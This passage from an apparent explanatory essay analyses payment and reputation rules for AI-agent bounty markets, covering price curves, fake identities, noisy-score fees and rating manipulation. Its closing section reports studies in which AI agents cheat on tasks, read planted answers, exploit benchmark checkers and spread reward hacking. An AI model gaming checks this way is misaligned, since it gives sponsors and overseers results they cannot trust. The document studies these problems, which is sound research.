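| Raffle: $600 shared equally among names with a gain of at least 3 | Alice $300, Carol $300 | Alice submits her two steps under two names | Alice $400, Carol $200 |
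| Bonus: $100 per point plus $50 per step | Alice $1,100, Carol $450 | Alice cuts one step in two | Alice $1,150, Carol $450 |

Under winner-take-all, the stranger takes the whole prize for an improvement a thousandth the size of Alice's. The two prizes and the raffle fail because each name Alice uses has a gain of 5, which beats Carol's 4 and clears the raffle's threshold. The bonus fails because Alice decides what counts as a step. If she split one step into ten, she would earn nine extra bonuses, or $450, for the same work.

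### Paying for the rise in the score

These tricks stop working if the sponsor pays only for the rise in the score. At $100 per point, Carol earns $400 and Alice $1,000, whatever names they use and however they split their work. The stranger earns $1 for adding 0.01, and Alice keeps her $1,000.

The price per point doesn't have to be constant. The sponsor can publish a price curve Φ before the contest starts, and pay for a step from score *a* to score *b*:

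pay = Φ(*b*) − Φ(*a*)

Alice then earns Φ(9) − Φ(4) for her first step and Φ(14) − Φ(9) for her second. The Φ(9) terms cancel, so her total is Φ(14) − Φ(4), the same as for a single step from 4 to 14.

No other rule based only on a step's start and end scores has this property. Let *r*(*a*, *b*) be the pay for a step from *a* to *b*. If agents can never gain by splitting a step at a middle score *m*, or by merging two steps into one, then:

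*r*(*a*, *b*) = *r*(*a*, *m*) + *r*(*m*, *b*)

Let Φ(*x*) be the pay for going straight from the starting score to *x*. If *a* is the starting score, the equation becomes Φ(*b*) = Φ(*m*) + *r*(*m*, *b*), so the pay for the step from *m* to *b* must be Φ(*b*) − Φ(*m*).

If a rule paid the square of the gain, an agent would earn 100 credits for one 10-point improvement but only 10 credits in total for ten 1-point improvements. Agents would hold back small improvements until they could submit them together, and other agents couldn't build on them in the meantime.

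Under the price curve, an agent gains nothing by submitting under extra names because the formula doesn't depend on who submits a step. Copying doesn't reduce what earlier contributors receive, since the sponsor fixes each payment at acceptance and never revises it.

The idea comes from prediction markets, where the economist Robin Hanson proposed paying each forecaster for the change they make to the current forecast. Jacob Abernethy and Rafael Frongillo adapted it to machine-learning contests in 2011. Zanolini and Le work out what it needs in a contest with free identities and no referee.

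The guarantees require that the same entry always gets the same score. The proof that no other rule works also assumes that agents can stop at any intermediate score. This is realistic for better.codes, where a solver can always claim a weaker bound than it has proved. One solver there made five consecutive improvements of 0.01 bits. A bonus per step would have paid that solver five times, but the price curve would have paid the same as for a single improvement of 0.05 bits.

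An entry is protected against copying only once it has been accepted. If other agents can see it before it is scored, one of them can copy it, get the copy processed first and collect the whole payment. The platform therefore has to keep entries hidden until it has scored them.

The sponsor must also be able to afford the highest possible score. In the first six weeks of the main better.codes leaderboard, 81 accepted proofs raised the bound by 15.15 bits, to 68.15. At $100 per bit, that progress would have cost $1,515, but a sponsor that promised to pay for every bit up to the contest's target of 128 would need $7,500 in total. The organisers have made no such promise, and the Ethereum Foundation says it may adjust the terms for awards.

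### Choosing the curve

The price curve prevents tricks, but its shape determines who gets the money. The NanoGPT speedrun is a contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Entrants cut the time from 45 minutes to about 40 seconds in 91 steps. Zanolini and Le calculated how two curves would have divided a budget:

| Price | First 10 steps | Last 41 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed amount per second saved | 85% | 3% |
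| Fixed amount per percentage improvement (a logarithmic curve) | 43% | 27% |

At a fixed price per second saved, cutting the time from 40 minutes to 20 earns 20 times as much as cutting it from 2 minutes to 1. The logarithmic curve pays the same for both because each halves the time. If late improvements are harder to find, the logarithmic curve gives agents more reason to keep looking, though it doesn't measure how much work each improvement took.

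### Replaying a contest with $20,000 in prizes

The Quantum Safe Bitcoin (QSB) challenge, held in September and October 2026, was a contest to write faster code for a defence of Bitcoin against quantum computers. It offered $14,000 in prizes for the top three solvers in each of two periods, and a $6,000 raffle shared equally among everyone who improved the best score by at least 3% in total.

Zanolini and Le applied these rules to the public record of one of the contest's two tracks, which had 44 accepted steps by 27 solvers. Three solvers worked for the sponsoring firms and could not win prizes, so the hypothetical payments went only to the other 24. The winner of the second period would have earned $6,000 under one name, but could have earned $9,600 by splitting the same steps between two names and taking both first and second prize.

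If the solver had used three names and also collected extra shares of the raffle, their gain would have risen from $3,600 to $4,167. Two solvers could also have gained $3,286 between them by pooling their steps under one name. Zanolini and Le don't claim that anyone did any of this. The winner in the replay came second in the official ranking, which combined both tracks.

They also added an imaginary copier, who took the final best entry and improved it by the smallest step actually recorded. A winner-take-all rule would have paid the copier the whole $20,000, while a price curve with one fixed price would have paid $2.48.

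QSB's actual rules would have paid this copier nothing, but they would have rewarded a slightly larger improvement. Beating the final score by 0.42% would have qualified for the raffle and earned $315.79, all of it from other solvers' shares. So small a gain would have qualified because the 3% threshold evidently refers to the starting score, and the best score had risen about sevenfold by the end.

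With one fixed price, the three best-paid solvers would have received 48% of the money, compared with 67% under QSB's rules. But QSB's organisers divided the contest into two periods because early entrants made very large gains, including one step of 159%, and could have put the prizes out of reach for everyone who came later. When Zanolini and Le gave each period its own price to match QSB's two budgets, a unit of late progress earned about 15 times as much as a unit of early progress. Six solvers would then have received $18,000 for ten late steps, and the top three would again have received 67% of the money.

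The replay shows how different rules would have divided the money for work people had already done, but not what they would have done under those rules.

### Why a noisy score pays for luck

A proof checker gives the same result every time, but many useful scores vary from run to run. Zanolini and Le took a program that trains a small language model for five minutes and changed only a variable's name. They ran the renamed program 20 times, comparing each run with a fresh run of the original and accepting the change whenever it scored better. They accepted it eight times. At $100 for each improvement of 0.001 bits per byte, a measure of how well the model predicts text, those eight acceptances would have earned $8,480.

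Call 0.001 bits per byte one point. For a useless entry, the measured gain is pure error. If the errors follow a normal distribution and the sponsor pays whenever the gain is above zero, the average payment per attempt is:

*λ* × *s*/√(2π)

Here *λ* is the price per point and *s* is the standard deviation of the measured gain. An agent that can submit useless entries for free will earn this amount repeatedly.

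Requiring a bigger gain makes lucky passes rarer but can't eliminate them. With enough luck, a useless entry could get any set of scores that a real improvement might get, so a rule that pays for those scores must sometimes pay the useless entry too. If the rule never takes money back, a useless entry earns money on average.

The argument assumes that errors can be any size, as in a normal distribution. If no run could be wrong by more than 50 points, a measured gain of more than 100 points would have to be at least partly real, and the sponsor could safely pay for it.

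A sponsor will struggle to take money back after a bad measurement if the operator can abandon its account. The sponsor could ask for a deposit, but it would have to be large. In one of Zanolini and Le's designs, removing nearly all the profit from luck required a deposit of about $3,260 per accepted step, roughly twice what the average step earned.

### Fresh runs and a fee

Zanolini and Le instead propose that the sponsor use one set of runs to decide whether to accept an entry, then measure the gain again on fresh runs to decide the payment. The sponsor would also charge a fee for every entry, accepted or not.

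Fresh runs help for the same reason that rescoring a contest's winner does. In the simulation, the standard deviation of a single run is 37.9 points. The sponsor compares the average of three runs of each program and accepts gains of at least 30.9 points. A useless entry passes 15.9% of the time. When it does, its measured gain averages about 47 points on the runs used to accept it, but only about 12 points on fresh runs, with negative results counted as zero.

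The fee then covers the luck that remains:

fee = *p* × *λ* × *s*/√(2π)

Here *p* is the chance that a useless entry passes, and *s* is now the standard deviation of the gain on the fresh runs. At $31.47 per point, the fee is 0.159 × 31.47 × 12.35, or about $62.

Each simulated contest had a budget of $20,000 and 20 honest entrants with two entries each. A luck-seeker added 100 copies of the current best entry.

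| Payment rule | Luck-seeker's average profit |
|---|---|
| Pay on the runs that decided acceptance | $16,707 |
| Pay on fresh runs | $6,172 |
| Pay on fresh runs, with a fee of $61.78 | −$5 |
| Pay on fresh runs, with a fee of $92.67 | −$3,094 |
| Pay on fresh runs, with a fee of $61.78, but useless entries are twice as noisy | $10,036 |

Zanolini and Le set the fee equal to the average reward from luck, so the result of about zero confirms the arithmetic but isn't independent evidence that the fee would work. A more realistic test used errors drawn from their own training runs instead of a normal distribution. In that test, the reward from luck per attempt was between 2% lower and 3% higher than the formula predicts.

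A sponsor should charge more than the minimum fee of $61.78. At that fee, the luck-seeker broke even on average but still finished ahead in 46% of contests, compared with 13% at the higher fee. An operator with unlimited funds could also keep submitting until it was ahead and then stop.

Another reason for a higher fee is that an agent can split an improvement into ten pieces to get ten chances to be lucky. In Zanolini and Le's model, a nonrefundable fee of about $127 removes the gain from splitting if all the pieces are equally noisy.

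Honest entrants also pay the fee. At $61.78 per entry, each paid about $124 in fees and earned $1,005. A fee of $127 would cost each about $254, a quarter of their earnings. The burden is heaviest for small improvements, which may earn less than the fee.

The sponsor also has to run the current best entry again for every comparison. QSB compared each new entry's single run with the stored score of the current best, which may have been high by luck. Suppose all the entries are useless and each gets one run. After eight of them, the next has to beat the highest of nine earlier scores, so its chance of passing falls from 50% to 10%. Honest agents with small improvements would also have to beat that inflated score.

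### What the fee leaves open

The formula assumes that the sponsor knows how noisy the entries will be, but agents write the code and can make it noisier. Zanolini and Le describe no way to prevent this. In the table, useless entries with twice the expected noise earned $10,036 despite the fee.

Setting the fee for the worst case would be expensive for honest entrants. Ordinary changes to the training program produced standard deviations from 11 to 112 points. The noisiest change would require a fee of about $422, so two entries would cost an honest entrant 84% of its average earnings.

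Honest agents may also prefer noisy code. An improvement worth 20 points would usually fall short of the 30.9-point margin, so extra noise makes it more likely to pass. If its runs were twice as noisy, the agent would earn 42% more on average.

The sponsor can also run out of money. With exact scores, the total payment depends only on the starting and final scores. When each step is measured afresh, the measurement errors add up, and Zanolini and Le had set the price so that payments would match the budget only on average. Payments exceeded the budget plus fees in 35% of simulated contests at the higher noise level and 42% at a lower one.

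Reducing all payments proportionally at the end would keep the total within budget. But an entrant's pay would then depend on what others did later, so copies and lucky entries could again take money from earlier contributors. The sponsor could instead keep a reserve, but it would have to be large, because without fees the most expensive 2.5% of contests cost at least $32,000 to $37,000, depending on the payment rule.

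Finally, someone honest has to run the tests. An accepted entry needs 12 runs, which take an hour of computing if each run lasts five minutes, and the model doesn't include any pay for this work.

### Searching for luck before submitting

An entry fee does not affect attempts that an agent makes on its own machine. *ECDSA.Fail* (Long, Pender and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest where this mattered. More than 100 people and their AI agents tried to shrink a circuit that a quantum computer could use to attack the digital signatures that protect Bitcoin. The score was the number of qubits (a quantum computer's basic units of memory) multiplied by the average number of resource-intensive operations. Entrants cut it by 86% in about eight weeks.

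The contest's software tested each circuit on 9,024 inputs calculated from a digital fingerprint of the circuit, to stop entrants from preparing for known tests. But an entrant could include a number that changed the fingerprint without affecting how the circuit worked. An agent could therefore try different numbers until it drew inputs that hid the circuit's errors or needed fewer operations.

The tests ruled out seriously faulty circuits but not slightly faulty ones. A circuit that fails on 0.1% of inputs has about one chance in 8,300 of passing all 9,024 tests, so a program that can try thousands of numbers will probably find one that produces a set of tests the circuit passes. At an error rate of 1%, the program would need more than 2¹²⁸ attempts, which is impossible in practice.

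Long and colleagues classified 400 accepted entries and found that 19 only redrew the test inputs. About half of the entries they audited combined a redraw with a real change to the circuit. But redraws explain little of the overall progress. When they tested a sample of 42 entries on the same 50,000 random inputs, the circuits almost always gave the right answer, and adjusting the scores for errors made little difference.

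Long and colleagues don't describe any payments to entrants. A market that paid for every rise in the score would have paid for the redraws as well. Zanolini and Le recommend choosing the inputs after submission, using random numbers that the entrant can't influence. Each new draw would then require a new entry and another fee.

The NanoGPT speedrun has a similar weakness, because entrants decide how many training runs to make and which records to post.

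### Credit for work that others build on

Paying for each improvement in score also undervalues changes that make later gains possible. In ECDSA.Fail, one redesign cut the number of qubits only from 1,168 to 1,167, but it removed an obstacle to further reductions, and later entries reached 1,151. Long and colleagues also point out that a single score can discourage redesigns that worsen results before improving them.

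In an example from Zanolini and Le, Carol makes a change worth 1 point by itself. Three later changes by other people would be worth 1 point each without hers, but are worth 4 points each with it. They add 12 points in total, and 9 of those depend on Carol's work. At $100 per point, she earns only $100.

A platform could let later contributors name the work they used and pay the people they name, but it can't tell whether Alice is naming Carol or a second account of her own. If naming someone raised the combined pay of the two accounts, Alice could profit by naming her second account. If it lowered the pay of the person doing the naming, honest contributors would lose money by giving credit. When contributors can lie without losing anything, the platform can avoid both problems only by paying nothing for being named.

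When lying has a cost, the limit is:

credit for being named ≤ cost of hiding a real source + cost of naming a false one

Suppose an agent that hides a source faces an average penalty of $10, and one that names a false source loses a stake of $15. The platform can then pay an agent up to $25 for being named as a source. To pay more, it has to get better at detecting lies or require a larger stake.

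### Removing a change to see what it contributed

The platform could measure the contribution instead of asking about it. In Zanolini and Le's method, it scores four versions of the solution. Take Carol's change and one of the later ones:

| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| With both changes | 5 |
| With Carol's change only | 1 |
| With the later change only | 1 |
| With neither | 0 |

Together, the two changes add 3 points more than the sum of what each adds alone (5 − 1 − 1 + 0 = 3). The later contributor pays Carol a royalty of half the value of those 3 points, or $150. With three such contributors, Carol earns $550 in total, and each contributor keeps $250 of their $400.

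The later contributor has to pay the royalty. If the sponsor paid it, an agent could split a change worth 6 points into two halves worth 1 point each alone but 6 together, submit them under two names, and collect an extra $200 for a connection between the halves that it had created itself. When the later contributor pays, the agent only moves money between its own accounts.

Under the basic price curve, a contributor can earn more by splitting a change and choosing when to submit each part. A royalty of exactly half also prevents this. Suppose Alice has a change worth 5 points on its own. A clash with Bob's coming change would subtract 3 points, and a good fit with Dana's later one would add 2. If Alice submits her change whole, she can earn at most the value of 5 points, by going first. If she submits the clashing part before Bob's change and the helpful part after Dana's, she can earn the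 value of 7. When contributors share both gains and losses equally, she earns the value of 4.5 points whatever the order. Zanolini and Le prove that, among royalties of this type, only the equal split has this property.

However, people can lose money when later work clashes with theirs. A version that shares only the gains avoids this, but it sometimes lets Alice profit from timing again.

An agent can exploit both versions by copying another agent's change. Suppose Carol's change is worth 4 points, and Bob submits a change worth 2 points along with a renamed copy of hers. Removing Carol's original now has no effect, because the copy does the same job. The equal split treats the two as a clash and moves $200 from Carol to Bob, so he earns $400 and she earns $200. If the platform shares only gains, Bob can't take her money, but he can still use the copy to avoid a royalty he owes.

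### When the earlier work can't be removed

The method also requires that the solution still works after the platform removes a change. Zanolini and Le tested this on better.codes with 24 pairs of accepted proofs, in which the second proof came directly after another solver's and used definitions or results from it. They deleted the earlier solver's contributions and tried to rebuild the later proof. The rebuild failed in 22 pairs and ran past the one-hour limit in the other two, so the platform would have had no score to compare in any of them.

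The later solvers might still have managed without the earlier work. In one pair, the deleted material was just an alternative name and a three-line result. In 13 of the 21 pairs where the cause of the failure was clear, only parts inherited from the earlier solver broke, and the later solver may not have needed them.

A sponsor could treat every failed rebuild as showing complete dependence on the earlier work, and count the later solver's whole gain as shared. On the main leaderboard, a 50% royalty would then have moved 3.5% of the budget. But this rule would overpay for a three-line result that anyone could have written, and later solvers could avoid the charge by rewriting the earlier work under new names.

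Even when removal works, measuring the effect can take many training runs. Zanolini and Le calculated that they would need about 132 runs, or 13 hours of computing, to detect a joint effect worth 1% of the score in their language-model experiment. When they tried to measure one such effect with 40 runs, the result was anywhere from −13 to 155 points, so they couldn't tell whether the two changes helped each other.

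For now, a sponsor that wants to reward groundwork probably needs a person to judge it. The sponsor could set aside part of the budget for reusable results or promising redesigns, and pay out the rest according to how much each contribution raises the score. The terms of better.codes already allow such judgment, since the organisers can decide how to value a contribution that builds on someone else's.

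## Fake identities and reputation

With a price curve, an agent earns the same under one name as under ten. But most markets also give each account something, such as starter credits, a vote or a clean record, so an operator can get more by opening more accounts.

### What ten accounts bring

The table assumes that the platform ignores an agent's votes and calls for itself, but can't tell that ten accounts share an operator.

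| | One account | Ten accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Starter credits, at 200 each | 200 | 2,000 |
| Votes the operator can add to each asset | 0 | 9 |
| Callers the operator can add to each asset | 0 | 9 |
| Good ratings the operator can give each agent | 0 | 9 |
| Spare identities after a penalty | 0 | 9 |

An agent would need to win about 29 median-sized EvoMap bounties to earn 2,000 credits after commission. Nine votes can also matter a lot when very few assets have any votes.

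Spare accounts weaken penalties too. Under the April 2026 version of EvoMap's reputation rules, three quarantines in quick succession add 5, 15 and 30 penalty points, which would take an agent's reputation from 50 to 0. Penalties shrink by 3% a day, so the agent would need about a month to get back to 30 and full credit income. An operator who opens a new account avoids the wait and may collect another starter gift.

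### Why newcomers have to pay dues

Reputation is the usual remedy for cheating, because a cheat loses future business. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies what happens when people can change their names for free.

In their model, players meet at random and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point. If both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the cooperator loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

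If names are permanent, players can keep cooperating by punishing anyone who cheated in the previous round. But a player who can change names at will can cheat for 2 points, then return under a new name and be welcomed as a newcomer.

Having newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from established players at first can remove the temptation to cheat and then change names. Suppose an established player cheats each newcomer once. A player who cheats gains 1 extra point, but after changing names loses 1 point in the next round instead of gaining 1. That is a difference of 2 points, so cheating isn't worthwhile.

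These dues also burden honest newcomers, so Friedman and Resnick looked for a better system. In theory, players could trust every newcomer until somebody cheats, then all stop cooperating for good, but a single mistake would end all cooperation. Friedman and Resnick proved that in a large population with occasional mistakes or a few malicious players, no equilibrium sustains much more cooperation than the one with dues.

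EvoMap did the opposite in early 2026 by giving each newcomer 200 credits. It requires a reputation of at least 65 for larger bounties, which is a kind of probation, but an operator can profit from unused assets before reaching that threshold.

### How an agent nobody uses reaches the top tier

EvoMap's full formula, in the April 2026 version, adds a term for use to the short form given earlier:

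reputation = 50 + (25*P* + 12*CU* + 13*G*) × *n*/30 − deductions

*P* (promotion rate), *G* (average GDI ÷ 100) and *n* (assets published, up to 30) are the same as before. *C* is the average stated confidence of the promoted assets that other agents have fetched. *U* is the number of assets that others have reused, divided by 5 and capped at 1.

An agent might have 30 assets, all promoted but never used, with an average GDI of 40. This GDI is realistic for unused assets, since Ye and colleagues' test assets reached 40.2 with the best self-reported figures.

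| Term | Calculation | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Starting value | | 50 |
| Promotion rate | 25 × 1 | 25 |
| Confidence backed by use | 12 × *C* × 0 | 0 |
| Average GDI | 13 × 0.40 | 5.2 |
| **Reputation** | | **80.2** |

EvoMap calls the tier from 80 to 100 "Outstanding". The agent reaches it mainly through its promotion rate, and promotion depends on a score that authors largely fill in themselves. EvoMap's maturity factor, *n*/30, counts publications whether or not anyone used them.

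This agent's reputation passes 65 after 15 assets, and it can then take larger bounties. After 20 assets its reputation passes 70, and EvoMap begins to count its self-reported figures in full. If the formula inferred earlier for the Intrinsic score is right, this would raise the GDI of an asset with the best figures from about 40 to about 43, and its pay from 2 credits per call to 5. Each promotion earns 20 credits and each publication costs 2, so the 30 assets also earn the operator a net 540 credits. Ten such accounts would earn 5,400.

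An agent with real customers can rank lower. If other agents regularly use its assets but the platform has rejected 30% of those assets, its reputation is about 78 with a stated confidence of 0.8 and an average GDI of 55.

Parts of the rule are sound. Two lucky promotions raise a new agent's reputation by only about 2 points. Assets still awaiting a decision don't count towards the promotion rate, so an agent can't improve it by uploading a large batch. The rule penalises withdrawn assets more than rejected ones, because other agents may have relied on them. EvoMap also multiplies confidence by use, so an agent gains nothing from confident claims about assets that nobody has tried.

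However, the usage term counts agents separately even when the same operator runs them. If an operator uses a second account to reuse five of its first agent's assets, and the first agent states a confidence of 0.99, the first agent's reputation rises by almost 12 points to 92.

EvoMap also halves the deduction for rejected assets if an agent has published no more than five. An operator that publishes 50 assets from one account and has them all rejected ends up with a reputation of 30. If it spreads them over ten accounts, each ends up with 40.

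### Ratings with no transaction behind them

A market could instead ask customers to rate agents. ERC-8004, a standard that went live on Ethereum in January 2026, lets agents register an identity on a blockchain and collect public ratings. *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026) covers every registration and rating on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026, a total of 173,473 registered agents and about 155,000 ratings.

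| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | 3,058 | 29,444 | 122,798 |
| Ratings with no payment proof or task link | 98.7% | 100.0% | 99.3% |
| Median cost of moving an agent past a score of 90 | $0.055 | $0.0042 | $0.0027 |
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated | 73.5% | 59.2% | 90.6% |
| Rated agents with no ratings left after removing flagged reviewers | 15.8% | 77.9% | 86.8% |

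Genuine customers might not have attached evidence. To check this, Xiong and colleagues searched Base for the type of transfer that agents' customers normally use to pay. Only 6.2% of reviewers had sent such a transfer to anyone.

The cost of moving a score is low because most agents have few ratings. If an agent has *n* ratings with an average of *m*, the number of perfect ratings of 100 needed to reach an average of 90 is:

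*k* = *n* × (90 − *m*)/(100 − 90), rounded up

An agent with four ratings that average 85 needs two more ratings. The median agent needed one, and 68–88% of agents needed five or fewer, depending on the blockchain. On Base, the median agent had received $0.70 in payments, about 259 times the cost of a fake rating.

This calculation assumes ratings stop at 100, but the ERC-8004 contract accepts almost any number. The most-rated agent had 1,552 ratings with an average of 99.9, and a single rating of about −155,000 would have cut its average to zero. Using the median instead of the average would prevent this, but wouldn't protect an agent with few ratings. Rated agents on Base had about four ratings each, so five fake ones, which would cost little more than a cent in total, would outnumber the real ones.

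The contract stops owners from rating their own agents, but it checks only the owner's address, so an owner can send the rating from a new wallet. Xiong and colleagues looked for such cases by tracing who first funded each reviewer's wallet and flagging reviewers who shared a funding source.

A common funding source doesn't prove that one operator controls the wallets. Nookplot's account on Base, for example, registered 6,975 agent identities and transferred 6,909 of them to different addresses. If a platform like that also funded its users' wallets, the test could flag all of them. But the ratings looked automated too. The largest groups reused the same scores and labels across many agents, and one reviewer on Base rated a single agent 1,181 times.

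Among agents that also had ratings from unflagged reviewers, flagged reviewers raised the median agent's score by 11 points on Ethereum but lowered it by 9 on BNB Smart Chain. Some of the flagged activity may therefore have been bulk rating by programs, or attacks on rivals, rather than self-promotion.

ERC-8004's specification warns against averaging every rating and tells users to choose which reviewers to trust. Other services are meant to rate the reviewers, but Xiong and colleagues found that no such services existed yet.

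### When a good reputation is worth cashing in

A good reputation may not stop an agent from cheating, even if the agent earned it honestly. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent whose reputation brings in business. In each period, the agent can either serve its customers for a fee or take what they have entrusted to it and start again under a new name.

A better reputation gives the agent more to lose, but also more to steal. When reputation changes slowly and there is no stake, the temptation to cheat grows with reputation if:

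*θ* > *f*/(1 − *β*)

Here *θ* is the share of the business that the agent could steal, *f* is its honest fee as a share of the business, and *β* is the present value of a credit earned next period. In one of their simulations, the agent can steal 70% of the business and earns a fee of 6%, with *β* = 0.9. The right-hand side is then 0.6, so temptation grows.

Suppose a new name costs 50 credits, and ignore the small income it would earn at first:

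| Business per period | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
|---|---|---|
| 400 credits | 24 ÷ 0.1 = 240 | 280 − 50 = 230 |
| 1,000 credits | 60 ÷ 0.1 = 600 | 700 − 50 = 650 |

The agent stays honest while it is small and cheats once it has a good reputation. If it valued the future more, at a *β* of 0.95, honesty would be worth 1,200 credits in the second case and the agent would keep its customers. Agents with frequent customers have a higher *β* because the next payment comes sooner.

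This result is theoretical and uses no data from a real market. Escrow also reduces *θ*, since an agent can't run off with credits it hasn't yet received. The model fits best where agents take payment in advance or manage customers' money.

Gatta and colleagues also compared two penalties for cheating. In their simulations, forcing a cheat to start again under a new name generally deterred more cheating than lowering its score, because the cheat lost its whole track record. EvoMap's fading penalties leave an agent's promotion rate intact, so they are closer to the weaker penalty. But the simulations give each operator only one identity at a time, so they don't cover an operator with ten accounts that can lose one and continue with the other nine.

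### Ratings that cost money to fake

A platform can also rate sellers by who pays them. Simply counting payments doesn't work, because an operator can pay itself. *Anduin* (Ramji, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) instead starts from the sellers a particular buyer already pays, finds those sellers' other customers, and looks at where else those customers spend money.

Suppose a buyer has spent $10 with a translation agent. Another customer has spent $6 with the same translator and $8 with a programmer. The programmer's rating, as calculated for the first buyer, is $6, the smallest of the three amounts that link them.

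An operator can create fake customers to promote its own programmer, but those customers have to pay the translator real money. If a hundred of them pay 6 cents each, they spend $6 in total, and the rating they produce can't exceed $6. Their payments to the operator's own programmer cost only transaction fees, but can't raise the rating above what the translator received.

Ramji and colleagues tested this on 66.1 million payments made over 157 days through x402, a system that lets programs pay for online services automatically. The payments totalled $6.1 million, with a median of one cent. For 813 buyers who later tried a new seller, they checked how highly each method had ranked that seller and calculated the cost of putting a fake seller first for all of them.

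| Method | Buyer's next seller ranked first | Cost of faking first place |
|---|---|---|
| Number of customers | 3.7% | $217,539 |
| Number of shared customers | 23.2% | $358 |
| Anduin's best version | 22.8% | $8,259 |

Anduin's best version was therefore about as accurate as counting shared customers, but it cost 23 times as much to fool. The $8,259 was equal to 20% of what the 813 buyers had spent over 90 days.

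Attacks on selected buyers cost much less. Reaching first place for the largest buyer cost $291, although that buyer had spent $12,612. The attack would be profitable for a seller that expected to make more than $291 from that buyer. A place in the top 25 for all 813 buyers cost $554.

The test also covers few buyers. Of 136,646 buyers, only 3,656 paid anyone in the following 30 days, and the 813 were those whose first new seller was already established. The test measured whether buyers chose a seller, not whether they were satisfied.

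### Capping what buyers can lose

Another approach is to limit the damage false ratings can do. In *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026), each agent extends a limited amount of trust to others, measured in money. A payment goes through only if a chain of trust connects the buyer to the seller and has enough unused capacity. The system reserves that capacity until the buyer reports on the work. A good report frees it and adds direct trust between the two, while a bad report removes it permanently.

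Suppose honest agents have extended 10 credits of trust to each of two accounts run by the same dishonest operator. Honest agents can then have at most 20 credits at risk with that operator at any moment. The operator can't raise this limit by creating a thousand more accounts that trust each other without limit, because every payment from an honest buyer still has to pass through one of the two original links.

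Zhang and colleagues tested this with up to 10,000 fake identities. Under two simple policies that let payments grow with an agent's total good ratings or reported sales, 10,000 identities put 10,000 times as much money at risk as one did. Under AgentValve, the amount at risk was the same with 10,000 identities as with one.

A new seller can pay a nonrefundable fee to be trusted with the same amount at first. If it pays 10 credits, it can take at most 10 from its first victims, so it gains nothing by cheating and starting again under a new identity. The fee is a monetary form of Friedman and Resnick's dues.

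The system is not yet practical for most small payments. Zhang and colleagues built a network of 1,055 agents from Ethereum records and tried 100 payments, 44 of which failed because no route had enough trust to carry them. Even a simple payment cost about $0.04 to $0.21 to process, or 4 to 21 times the median x402 payment.

The limit also applies only at any one moment. If a buyer doesn't notice that the work is bad, the system eventually frees the reserved trust, and the seller can cheat again. Dishonest buyers can destroy several times as much trust between honest agents as they have paid to honest sellers by falsely reporting bad work. They can also block other payments by reserving trust and letting the deadline pass.

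### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy shuts out some honest participants, and an operator can find a way round any of them.

| Remedy | Whom it shuts out | How an operator could get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of personhood | People who can't or won't prove who they are, and agents without a human owner | Rent other people's identities |
| Deposits | Operators with little money | Cheat for more than the deposit, or get it back before anyone notices |
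| Payment-weighted ratings | New sellers, and buyers with no payment history | Own a service that the buyer already pays |
| Limits on exposure | Agents with few connections | Build trust through honest sales, then cheat up to the limit |
| One reward per account holder | Honest operators with several different agents | Open a separate main account for each agent |

Proof of personhood doesn't have to reveal anyone's name. Friedman and Resnick propose "once-in-a-lifetime" identifiers, which an issuer gives to each person once per marketplace. The identifier has no visible link to the person's real name, but someone who loses a good reputation can't get a second identifier. However, people could sell their identifiers. An operator who bought them for the equivalent of 50 credits each would still make a profit of 150 on each starter gift of 200.

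Deposits, like the stakes described earlier, deter cheating, but they also tie up honest agents' money. In Gatta and colleagues' model, a larger stake never makes an honest agent work harder and may reduce its effort, because the stake grows with the agent's business and so makes winning more customers less profitable. Platforms can reduce this problem by paying interest on deposits.

Chutes, a market for computing power, uses the last remedy in the table. According to a May 2026 copy of its rules, each account holder has a main key and can run several machines under separate working keys. Only the holder's highest-scoring working key earns a reward, and the others score zero. The rule doesn't stop a person from creating a second main key. But extra keys would bring little even without the rule, because 85% of the score depends on a machine's share of all the work done, and splitting the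 same work between ten keys leaves the total share unchanged.

EvoMap could apply the same principle by making each new account worth less. Delaying the starter gift until an agent wins its first bounty would not be enough, because an operator could post an 80-credit bounty, win it with a new account, and collect the 200-credit gift after paying only 12 credits in commission. To remove the profit, the gift would have to be 12 credits or less.

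## How AI agents behave when passing a check earns the reward

The operators in these examples set out to cheat, but an agent can also cheat when its operator has asked only for working code. In 2026 several research teams measured how often this happens and how cheating passes from one agent to another.

### Cheating without being told to

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents assignments that called for independent work but left a way to cheat within reach. In one, the agent wrote a piece for a job interviewer while log files pointed to another candidate's submission. Averaged over ten kinds of task, cheating scores ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. Even Claude Opus 5.5 tried to read planted proofs in 62% of the mathematics tasks. In several tasks, honest work could not pass the check. This gave agents a strong temptation to cheat, so the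 scores probably overstate how often they cheat in everyday work.

Adding the reminder "Solve the problem yourself and submit your own work" reduced cheating in some models. It cut GPT-6 Astra's cheating score from 47% to 4% and Claude Fable 5.1's from 46% to 16%, but Gemini 3.8 Flash's rose from 75% to 80%. The software around a model also affects how often it cheats. Muse Spark 1.3 cheated 42% of the time with its developer's own tools and 97% with a general-purpose set, so a market can't judge an agent by its model alone.

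AI agents seem more likely to look for the answer instead of deriving it when a task is difficult. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every model did this on a set of 20 hard coding tasks, mostly on the hardest ones.

Many checks are also easy to fool. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (Zhong, Segal and colleagues, 2026) audited 1,968 benchmark tasks and found that leading models could exploit the checkers of 323 (16%) knowing only the task description. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 30 programming tasks. Every leading agent scored near the maximum on the visible tests but lower on hidden tests that combined the same features. Some of that gap may be honest error, since features are harder to get right in combination.

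### One sentence about acceptance

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports the experiments closest to a bounty market. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents and fixed the design and analysis of each in advance.

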